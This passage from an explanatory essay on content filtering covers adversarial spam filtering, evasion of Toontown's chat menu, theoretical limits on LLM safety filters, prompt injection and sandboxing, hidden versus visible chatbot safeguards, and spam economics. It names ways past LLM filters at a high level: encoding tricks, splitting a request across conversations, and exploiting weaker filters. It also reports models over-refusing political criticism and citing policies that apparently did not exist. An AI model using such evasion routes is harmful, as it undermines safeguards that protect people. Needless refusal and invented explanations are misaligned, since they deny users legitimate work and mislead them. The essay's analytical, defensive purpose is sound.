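The formula treats the miss rate as fixed, but it changes as attackers and defenders adapt to each other. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game and works out each player's best move.

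In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam message that got through. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words and lost one point for each. The spammer knew exactly how the filter scored words, so the best move was to add the fewest words that would get the message past the threshold. If that took more than 20 words, the spammer sent the message unchanged. A real spammer faces a similar limit, since an advertisement that has been changed too much no longer sells anything.

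The filter lost one point for each miss and, in the mildest setting, ten for each false positive. Its best reply was to work backwards from each incoming message, identifying the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that message and adding up their probabilities.

In the invented example from naive Bayes, the word "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of wanted mail, and "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 20% of wanted mail. An ordinary filter multiplies these rates and estimates that both words appear in 0.2% of spam (20% × 1%) and 0.4% of wanted mail (2% × 20%). That halves the odds of spam from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the message gets through. But if every spammer who writes "free" also adds "meeting", the two words will appear together in 20% of spam, 50 times as often as in wanted mail. A filter designed for this tactic calculates odds of 200 to 1 and blocks the message.

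Dalvi and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. In a harder version of the game, the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead of adding new ones.

| Filter and spam | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
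| Anticipating filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words or fewer was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. A filter designed to account for these additions missed only as much spam as the ordinary filter had before the words were added, and it produced no false positives. Its design assumed that spammers would not send certain messages unaltered, so it could let through wanted mail that resembled them.

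That is also a weakness, because a spammer can go back to what the filter no longer expects. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the two sides never settled. The filter began to treat the words that spammers added as suspicious, so spammers dropped them. Once the filter treated those words as innocent again, spammers returned to them. Cormack's results on old and new spam gave an earlier hint of this rotation.

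The spammer in this game knew the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they found that attackers did not need perfect knowledge. For linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, they gave efficient methods of learning enough to evade the filter, and these worked on real spam data. Keeping a filter secret therefore offers limited protection.

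People who think defenders can manage the contest can also cite this game. The spammer always has another move, but every move takes some effort, and the filter can make the easiest ones stop working.

### Approved words and forbidden messages

Spammers can use any words, but Disney and its consultants had problems even when players could use only words or sentences the company had approved. Randy Farmer, one of the consultants, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles.

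Disney's project manager remembered a failure in KA-Worlds, an online project for children in hospital. Its designers had spent several weeks building menus from which children could put together sentences, using only ordinary grammar and safe nouns such as animals and cars. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to try it had used words from this allowlist to make a lewd sentence about a giraffe and a bunny.

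Toontown's menu of complete sentences prevented that kind of recombination. Disney expected children who wanted to chat freely to hand over their secret codes in person, perhaps in the playground. Then the company gave players houses they could furnish and show to visitors. To pass on a code, a host arranged the furniture in the shape of its first character. The visitor wrote the character down and chose "Okay" from the menu, and the host moved on to the next character. A commenter on Farmer's account remembered a quicker method, in which players jumped up and down to indicate numbers.

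Farmer had predicted something like this in 1996. When a designer mentioned that children would be able to push blocks around, Farmer joked that Disney had just invented "Block-Chat". A filter on Toontown's text would have found nothing wrong, because Disney had written every sentence and the players had agreed on another meaning for their actions between sentences.

The menu still stopped strangers from simply typing abuse at a child, because passing a code this way was slow and needed two willing players. But it could not meet the standard Disney set in 1996, that no child would ever be harassed.

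### What a filter cannot decide from the text

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give theoretical reasons to expect such failures whenever a filter tries to judge what a text means. For computer programs, they use Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Maliciousness is a property of behaviour that only some programs have, so no filter can correctly classify every program a language model might write.

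The theorem is about idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but point out that determining what real programs do is also hard, as decades of work on virus detection have shown.

They have another result for texts of limited length, which depends on a private code like the one in Toontown. They argue that if a reader can decode an innocent-looking text into a forbidden one, a filter that judges meaning should block both, because the reader gets the same information from either. If the model can apply any reversible code and the filter doesn't know which one the reader is using, any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one. The filter must then allow everything or block everything.

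This standard is so strict that a filter could stop nearly everyone who asks for something harmful in plain language and still fail it. The proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often could not do. It covers only filters that judge an answer alone, not those that also read the request, as the exchange classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ does.

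Reading the request still does not stop a user from asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot check the whole. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person. In theory, two different permitted answers would be enough, since a long series of them could encode any message.

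The user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, and a user who knows that much may not need the model. The alphabet contains the pieces of every dangerous text, but giving someone the letters teaches them nothing dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think people have to assess the practical risk case by case.

A provider could restrict a model to requests and answers approved in advance, but the model would then be an enormous lookup table, much like Toontown's menu, and the provider would still have to check every combination. Classifiers can make attacks harder, but Glukhov and colleagues prefer to treat misuse as a computer security problem. They recommend monitoring what users do and adding access controls, which determine the users and programs that can reach particular data or tools.

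### A filter with less computing power than its model

Running a filter as expensive as the model it protects would double the cost, so providers use much smaller filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference in size creates a weakness.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads requests before they reach the model. It rests on four assumptions:

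- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's builders can send the model requests and study the answers, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings.
- The filter must let through nearly all requests from some large and varied supply of innocent ones, so it cannot simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut from using many computers at once. Cryptographers have proposed several since 1996.

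Under these assumptions, an attacker can easily produce requests that lead some models to give harmful answers and that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. More training examples would not help, because the filter lacks the computing time to find any difference.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies only to harm that neither the model nor the filter can work out from the answer, such as a consequence that appears only later. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. They accept that a filter on answers is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. Plain instructions for a weapon are presumably closer to that case.

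The theorems establish only that such models exist, a weaker claim than Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), suggests. The 2025 paper concedes that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside body imposing a filter may not know how the model works internally. Its filter has to work for every model, so one exception rules out a general guarantee.

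There is some reason to take contrived cases seriously. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum network by exploiting a kind of contract flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine also reports that the 2025 paper inspired a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, which within months used the gap in computing power to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

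A provider could close the gap by making the filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the provider might as well use the filter in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that government auditors should be able to inspect a model's internals.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, separate classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that got past refusal training, so judgment is not necessarily more reliable once developers train it into the model. The linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ falls between the two approaches. It uses the model's own activations, so the theorem about outside filters does not cover it.

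### What a success is worth

These theorems rule out perfect filters, but they don't establish how hard a particular filter is to get past, and that difficulty matters a great deal. People could always get spam past email filters, but the filters kept email usable because most spam wasn't worth the effort of getting it through.

If a filter misses each attempt independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. At a cost of c per attempt, a success costs c/p on average, and the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. With a miss rate of 1% and a hypothetical cost of $1 per attempt, a success costs $100, which would make spamming unprofitable for almost anyone. But a thief who could sell a stolen customer database for $50,000 would still make a large profit. To make the theft unprofitable, the filter would have to miss fewer than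 one attempt in 50,000. Testers would need to see about 150,000 attempts in a row fail to be 95% confident of such a rate, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

Defenders can also shorten the time that a successful attack keeps working. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed OpenAI's plans to detect and block new attacks quickly, since one company can watch for them across all its users. But the first victims would still suffer, and Willison worried that combining defences that are each difficult, but not impossible, to beat would create "a false sense of security".

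Willison would rather reduce what an attacker can gain. A programming agent can work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where fixed rules limit the files it can open and the network connections it can make. An attacker who fools the agent is still bound by those rules, although the rules may contain mistakes. OpenAI took a similar approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry stolen data out of ChatGPT. The company says the mode does not keep malicious instructions from reaching the model. The mode also makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it only for people at higher risk.

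A sandbox is little help when the harm comes from the answer itself. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon only needs to read the reply, so there is no later action for a fixed rule to block. The provider can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or limit who may ask. Otherwise, it must rely on a filter that will sometimes miss harmful requests or replies.

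## The view that filtering is a decision about speech and needs notice, reasons and appeal

In both views so far, a filter's quality depends on its errors. Advocates of free expression ask who decided what counts as an error. Even a filter that made no mistakes by its owner's standard could block people without their knowing and leave them with nobody to complain to.

### Approval before publication

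Lawyers call it prior restraint when someone needs permission before publishing. American courts have long been more suspicious of this than of punishment after publication, because a censor who refuses a manuscript stops it before anyone else can judge whether the refusal was fair. When a court punishes a libel, readers have already seen the words, and the court gives its reasons in public.

Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, applied the term "prior restraint" to platforms' checks on posts as users upload them. Llansó, who worked at a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that better AI would not remove this restraint, though policymakers and technology companies often present AI as the answer to the filters' faults. A more accurate classifier wrongly blocks fewer posts, but every speaker still needs approval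 to post. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a study of European Union law, also classes upload filters as prior restraints.

The argument has legal force in the United States only when a government requires the filter. The Constitution doesn't stop a private website from refusing a post. Much of the case against private filters is therefore about how companies ought to behave.

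Companies usually defend automated moderation on the grounds that no staff could read everything posted on Facebook or YouTube. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, replies that it is unclear whether companies should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. An essay in the magazine Logic adds that a very large platform differs from a small one in complexity as well as size, although its owners still speak of a single "community". Unlike the members of a small forum, a billion users have no one person in charge whom they can argue with, and most of them had no say in the rules.

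*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) examines questions that accuracy does not settle. One of its cases is the video that a terrorist livestreamed while murdering worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload copies to Facebook about 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload. The software compared each file with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of about 800 versions of the video. Facebook shares a database of hashes with other large companies.

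Few people would object to that result, and matching against known files makes fewer mistakes than predicting whether a new post is harmful. But the companies keep the database closed even to outside auditors and researchers, so nobody outside knows whether each company's staff check the entries that other companies add. Facebook also boasted of removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda before anyone reported it, but it published removal figures only for al-Qaeda and ISIS, and the percentage leaves open who counts as a terrorist.

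Accurate enforcement can also spread the harm of a bad rule. Facebook once wrote its hate speech rules to treat all races alike, and the rules failed to protect subgroups such as black children. A classifier that enforced those rules perfectly would have left the same subgroups unprotected worldwide within seconds.

Gorwa and his co-authors also worry that people will stop arguing about rules once the filters run smoothly, and they offer spam as the example. Arpanet users in 1978 disagreed about what was wrong with the DEC message, but hardly anyone now asks who decides which email is unwanted. Most people would call that a success. A similar lack of debate is harder to accept for political speech, because disagreement is part of what the rules are supposed to protect.

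None of these critics expects automation to go away. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked platforms to keep their new automated moderation transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) concedes in its title that the change was not temporary. EFF also accepts that the software can spare human moderators from looking at horrific material all day.

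### Whether the blocked person finds out

Postel's 1975 scheme would have returned a "refused" notice to the host whose messages the network blocked. Email kept this practice only in part. The sender gets an error notice if a mail server rejects a message during delivery, but not if the server accepts it and files it as junk. There is good reason not to send a notice for junked mail, because spammers forge return addresses and many of the notices would go to strangers. The recipient can at least check the junk folder and retrieve a wanted message.

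Social media companies removed that safeguard when they began to demote posts, or show them to fewer people, because readers have no junk folder to search for the posts they missed. Gorwa and colleagues class demotion as soft moderation and distinguish it from hard moderation, such as removing a post. The author of a demoted post can still see it and may conclude that nobody found it interesting.

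One British blocklist shows what can happen when neither side knows. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps a confidential list of web addresses with images of child sexual abuse, and most large British internet providers block the pages on it. On December 5, 2008, the IWF added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, because it judged the cover photograph of a child potentially illegal. Customers of the main providers could no longer open the article, including its text, or the page describing the image, but they could still open the image file at its own address.

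The block also disrupted editing, because the providers applied it by sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few relay computers. Millions of people then seemed to share a handful of network addresses, which Wikipedia uses to identify unregistered editors. Wikipedia could no longer tell vandals from anyone else, so it banned anonymous editing from six providers, which served about 95% of British home users. Nearly all registered editors in the country had to ask for automatic blocks on their accounts to be removed.

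This disruption helped turn a quiet block into international news. On December 7 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protested that it knew of no country where the image had been ruled illegal. The IWF reviewed the decision under its appeals procedure and took the page off the list on December 9. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but gave the context, the image's age and its wide availability as reasons for the removal.

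The block was arguably not a false positive under the IWF's own rule, so a count of errors might have missed it. Even though the site was one of the best known in the world, the appeal was not resolved until four days after the block. A small site would have had a much harder time learning whom to ask if its readers had merely found a page missing.

### Two legal answers

American law gave library users a way to lift a block. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and three other justices, relied on how easily an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn the filter off. The government had assured the Court that adults would not have to explain their requests. Justice Kennedy's vote also depended on librarians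 doing this without significant delay.

Justice Stevens dissented and called the law a significant prior restraint on what adults could read. He argued that readers would rarely know what a filter was hiding, so they would not know whether it was worth asking for access. The objection is strong because a right to have a block lifted is of little use to someone who has not noticed the block.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, most of which took effect in February 2024, requires a company that hosts users' material to give a user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts that user's material as illegal or against its terms (Article 17). The duty covers demotion as well as removal. The company must identify the rule, describe the facts it relied on, disclose whether it used automation and explain how to contest the decision. Larger platforms must also handle complaints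 free of charge, and they may not use software alone to decide them.

Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much of what people call spam. A duty to explain each removal of spam would mostly have helped spammers. European lawmakers thus accepted part of the case for removing content without explanation, but only for this kind of material. They wrote the article for services that store what users post, so it probably does not cover a chatbot's refusal to answer.

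### Notice from a chatbot

Dave Willner, who worked on social media moderation before moving to AI, argued in a talk that the ways of steering language models have a lot of "shared DNA" with moderation (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Some free-speech groups now judge chatbots by the standards they developed for platforms.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined eight companies' models using a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty. Under that test, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear public rule, serve a legitimate aim such as public order, and go no further than that aim requires. The treaty does not bind companies, but Google, Anthropic and Meta have promised to respect human rights law.

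Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech. Only one, the French company Mistral AI, listed exactly which groups its rules protected, and none stated a legitimate aim. Google barred users from engaging in "hatred or hate speech" without defining either term. Most companies did better on openness towards users. Several explained refusals and allowed appeals against account suspensions, but those appeals do not help a user whose request was refused but whose account was not suspended.

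The ranking rewards permissiveness as well as clarity. Elon Musk's xAI, which had no hate speech rule to assess, received 11 of 16 points for its terms and policies, the highest score in that category. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is sure how standards developed for public speech apply to a private conversation with a machine. A refusal in a private chat may keep the user from finding something out, even though it removes nothing the user has published, and Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it.

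Outright refusals on lawful but controversial topics have become rare, according to the summary of *That Violates My Policies*, a report by The Future of Free Speech. There is modest evidence of softer moderation, in which a model argues against the position the user asked it to defend. Users can at least see this happening, unlike people whose posts are demoted.

The reasons that models give for refusing are a weak form of notice. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, described its tests of ten models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The models refused 34% of requests for material criticizing leaders and governments in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that do not. The testers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply.

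Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders. The same models then wrote the requested flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. A language model produces its explanation the same way as the rest of its answer, and the explanation may have nothing to do with what caused the refusal.

The Board wants companies to tell users which restriction affected an answer and which country it came from. Companies can do this when a separate classifier blocks a request, because they can record which classifier acted. It is much harder when the refusal comes from the model's training, because there may be no written rule to cite. The Board itself could not determine whether the pattern came from deliberate rules, the models' training text or something else.

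### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, described a safeguard that acted without users being able to see it. It covered requests about building the most advanced language models, such as work on the systems that train them or the design of specialized chips. Users could see when the model's separate safeguards for biology and hacking acted. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

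When this safeguard acted, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answer by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using a lightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic wrote in the card that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

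Anthropic worried that it would help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break that rule would also gain the most from doing so. The restriction also protected Anthropic's business. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls both motives legitimate and the concealment a serious mistake.

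Researchers objected loudly, and on June 11 Anthropic reversed the decision. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

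Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised that day, describes the replacement. In the company's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal labeled with a category. The changelog notes an earlier safeguard, but readers have to look elsewhere for the original description.

Anthropic had disclosed that the hidden safeguard existed, which is more than the IWF did for the pages on its list, but Anthropic had not planned to tell anyone when the safeguard acted. A customer who got poor code for training a model could not have known whether the cause was the safeguard, a badly worded request or the limits of the model. Someone testing Fable 5's abilities might have published a score that was too low. The claim of very few false positives was also hard to check, because customers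 had no way to notice and report them.

By autumn Anthropic was using visible fallback on its newer Opus models too. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users that they will see a notice and a label on the answer. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A user can edit the request, send feedback or, for some legitimate security and biology work, apply for looser restrictions. Feedback helps the company adjust the classifiers, but no one is obliged to reconsider the request, so users get notice and some explanation but no real appeal against a single block.

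### What notice teaches evaders

Anthropic's argument for secrecy has a sound basis. A visible block tells an attacker that one wording failed, and Lowd and Meek's work suggests how quickly attackers can learn from such hints. Suppose a company wants to block help with one dangerous procedure. If attackers can find exactly where the filter stops blocking, they can ask for something just outside it that is almost as useful. The company then has to add a safety margin by blocking similar requests, most of them harmless. If attackers cannot tell when the filter has acted, the company can make that margin smaller.

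Concealment can also waste an attacker's time. A spammer who doesn't know that a platform has hidden their posts may keep posting instead of opening a new account, as they would after learning of a ban. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies to disclose much more, but they accept that details of how a developer trained a model to block harmful content may help people get around the training.

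But determined attackers can often test for a hidden filter. A spammer can open an account with the email provider and check whether a message reaches the inbox. A rival AI company can run the code a model has written and measure how well it works. Ordinary customers have less reason to be suspicious, so a hidden safeguard may mislead them for longer than it misleads attackers.

How much a notice helps attackers depends on its detail. Attackers who are refused outright already know they have failed, so a plain notice gives them no new information. Naming the rule's category, such as biology, helps an innocent user object and gives most attackers little new information. The classifier's score would be far more useful to attackers, because they could see whether each change of wording brought them closer to the threshold. A company can therefore give notice and a general reason while keeping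 the score secret.

Anthropic now also discourages probing by billing users for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where Anthropic reports its lowest false positive rates. Users whom the classifiers block by mistake in those categories also pay.

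A company could test how much secrecy slows people trying to get past a classifier. It could give two groups of paid testers the same classifier, tell one group about every block and silently weaken the other group's answers, then compare how long each group took to find a reliable way past. Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 does not provide this comparison, because an automatic grader gave feedback to all the participants.

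The company would also have to measure how much its mistakes harm the people affected. In an invented example, a visible filter wrongly blocks 500 requests in a million, and each user loses two minutes rewording the request or switching models, or 1,000 minutes in total. A hidden filter wrongly weakens 50 answers in a million, but each user spends an hour on bad code before giving up, or 3,000 minutes in total. The hidden filter makes a tenth as many mistakes but wastes three times as much of harmless users' time. To waste less time than the visible filter, it would have to make fewer than 17 mistakes in a million requests.

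Appeals supply some of the missing figures for visible filters. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision, though these counts leave out people who don't complain. Outside auditors could estimate a hidden filter's false positive rate by examining a random sample of the requests it had acted on, without alerting attackers. Gorwa and colleagues found in 2020 that platforms were denying even trusted auditors access to their databases of prohibited content.

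## The view that abuse is stopped by cost and identity, not by reading the text

In 1978 the agency that ran the Arpanet could deal with the DEC message by telephoning the sender's boss. Spam became a daily nuisance only after anyone could send millions of messages for almost nothing and under a false name. Some people who fight abuse conclude that senders should have to pay something and identify themselves, and they doubt that reading the text will ever stop much abuse.

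An advertisement is spam if the recipient did not ask for it, whatever it says. *Spam isn't going away*, a 2018 post by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, describes a message offering cheap software development. It had an ordinary signature and used less bold type than much legitimate mail. The recipient's filter scored it as not spam, and it came from Google's mail servers, which hardly anyone can block without losing mail they want. The recipient knew it was spam only because they had not asked for it and would not have given out the address it went to.

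Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the argument to language models in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A phishing email may remind an employee of an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link, as plenty of honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. The model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argued again in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in the systems that scan incoming mail. Their argument is weaker when someone requests detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, because few people have an honest reason to do so.

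Security work is closer to the phishing case, because a security tester and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found in August 2026 that real attackers often simply claimed to have permission, and nobody can verify that claim from the text alone.

### What a spam message earns

In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, the computer scientist recalls reading a history of the war on drugs that attributed its failures to a poor understanding of the drug trade's economics. He came to think that security researchers understood spammers' business just as poorly, and that their technical measures had played "minor roles, at best".

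A spam campaign makes money as long as

d × s × m > c

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, s is the share of those that lead to a sale, m is the spammer's profit on each sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives the same condition but combines d and s into a "conversion rate", the chance that a message sent leads to a sale.

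| Measure | Effect on the spammer |
|---|---|
| Filtering the text | Lowers d |
| Teaching people to ignore spam | Lowers s |
| Cutting shops off from card payments | Lowers m |
| Shutting down servers, charging postage or checking identities | Raises c |

A filter that halves d also halves the income from each message. If c is close to zero, the spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many messages. Kanich and colleagues say filters pushed spammers to send more, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day.

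Nobody had a reliable figure for the conversion rate. To measure it without sending spam themselves, Kanich, Savage and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in the spam that passed through. The new links led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded visits but took no card details.

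Over 26 days, Storm addressed 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages, and mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The researchers counted 10,522 visits from real people, after excluding visits by other spam researchers' automated programs. Only 28 visitors reached the purchase page, about one for every 12 million messages. If all 28 had completed their orders, the revenue would have been $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages.

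Filters at the large providers worked very well on this campaign. Gmail let fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages into the researchers' test inboxes, and Hotmail let in none. But many smaller mail domains appeared to have no effective protection, and the spam continued.

Professional spammers reportedly charged just under $80 to send a million messages. The pharmacy probably kept about half of each sale, which left the spammer less than $4 per million messages. Anyone paying that rate would have lost heavily, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. They estimated that the whole network brought in about $7,000 a day. An earlier, widely quoted estimate from an IBM researcher was "millions and millions of dollars every day".

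They warn strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns. Still, margins this thin would make even a tiny charge effective. At a thousandth of a cent per message, postage would cost $10 per million messages, more than this campaign earned per million. Someone sending 30 emails a day would pay about 11 cents a year.

Engineers have proposed charges like this for years, some in money and some in computing time. A charge works only if most mail systems require it, and few will do so until it works. Spammers who use infected computers could also shift the charge to the computers' owners.

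*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and their merchants roughly $200 million in worldwide revenue. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost other people about $100. Spam can do this much damage while earning so little because the sender pays almost none of the cost, which is the strongest economic argument for raising c.

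### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of their business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

One order began with a message from a botnet called Grum. Its link led to a domain name registered in Russia and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

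| What the seller needs | Alternatives | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Setup fees and a wait of at least five days, often longer |

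Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to those banks. If a seller switched banks, investigators could identify the new one by placing a few orders, which would take less time than the seller needed to open another account.

The idea was soon tested. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and around the same time brand owners began making undercover purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card companies. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes and their banks over two years. A focused campaign severely reduced card sales of counterfeit software. Efforts against pharmacies were less careful and had less effect, although some programmes closed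 and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

A seller who lost a bank account could also lose money already earned, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. McCoy and colleagues write that a seller could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars this way and need weeks to find another bank.

The sellers adapted. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) reports that by 2016 specialist firms were offering counterfeiters card processing designed to survive complaints. McCoy considers these firms essential to the sellers' continued profits. If the firms charge for the extra risk, the campaign is still lowering m.

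This kind of control harms honest businesses too. Banks also class some legal trades, such as pornography, as high-risk, and many refuse them altogether. A payment company that accepts them may take 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop may pay under 2%. A seller in one of these trades can be blocked without anyone reading its website.

The evidence on payments comes mostly from one circle of researchers. Savage worked on all three of the larger studies, and McCoy on two. But other people ran the campaign against counterfeit software, and they had their own reasons for wanting it to work.

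### Four months without McColo

Shutting down a spammer's machines raises costs all at once. On November 11, 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after the *Washington Post* showed them what its customers were doing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) explains that McColo housed the controllers of six major botnets. With the controllers offline, the infected computers could no longer receive commands.

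Spamhaus, an organization that publishes blocklists, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low ones came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. McColo's botnets began sending again when another carrier, Telia, reconnected it. Telia ended the connection within hours.

Clayton examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider discarded as many as 900,000 messages on some days because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it discarded about 50,000 a day. The spam that blocklists caught also fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that the shutdown removed had been easy to catch without reading it, so a provider that relied on blocklists saw less improvement than the headlines suggested.

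Hines (2009), in *Google*, reported that spam had returned to its previous volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the McColo shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that volume fully recovered, even though 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction.

Four months of relief was a good result from disconnecting one company. It worked because several botnets depended on the same host, a mistake their owners had good reason not to repeat. Levchenko and colleagues later found that hosting is also one of the easiest things for a spammer to replace.

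### Proving where an email came from

Email was designed to let senders write any address in the "From" line, so anyone can write a message that claims to come from a bank. Three standards now let the receiving server check that claim.

1. The server looks up the bank's SPF record, a public list of machines allowed to send its mail, and checks whether the message came from one of them.
2. Under DKIM, the sender adds a digital signature made with a secret key. The server looks up the matching public key and checks that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message.
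3. Under DMARC, the server checks that a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. If neither matches, the bank's published policy asks the server to deliver the message anyway, treat it as junk or reject it.

These checks make it harder to impersonate the bank, but they don't show that a sender is honest. When Microsoft's Sender ID, an early system of this kind, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and truthfully declared that their spam came from those domains. By 2007 almost 40% of legitimate email complied with the standard. The software advertisement that Word to the Wise received in 2018 passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

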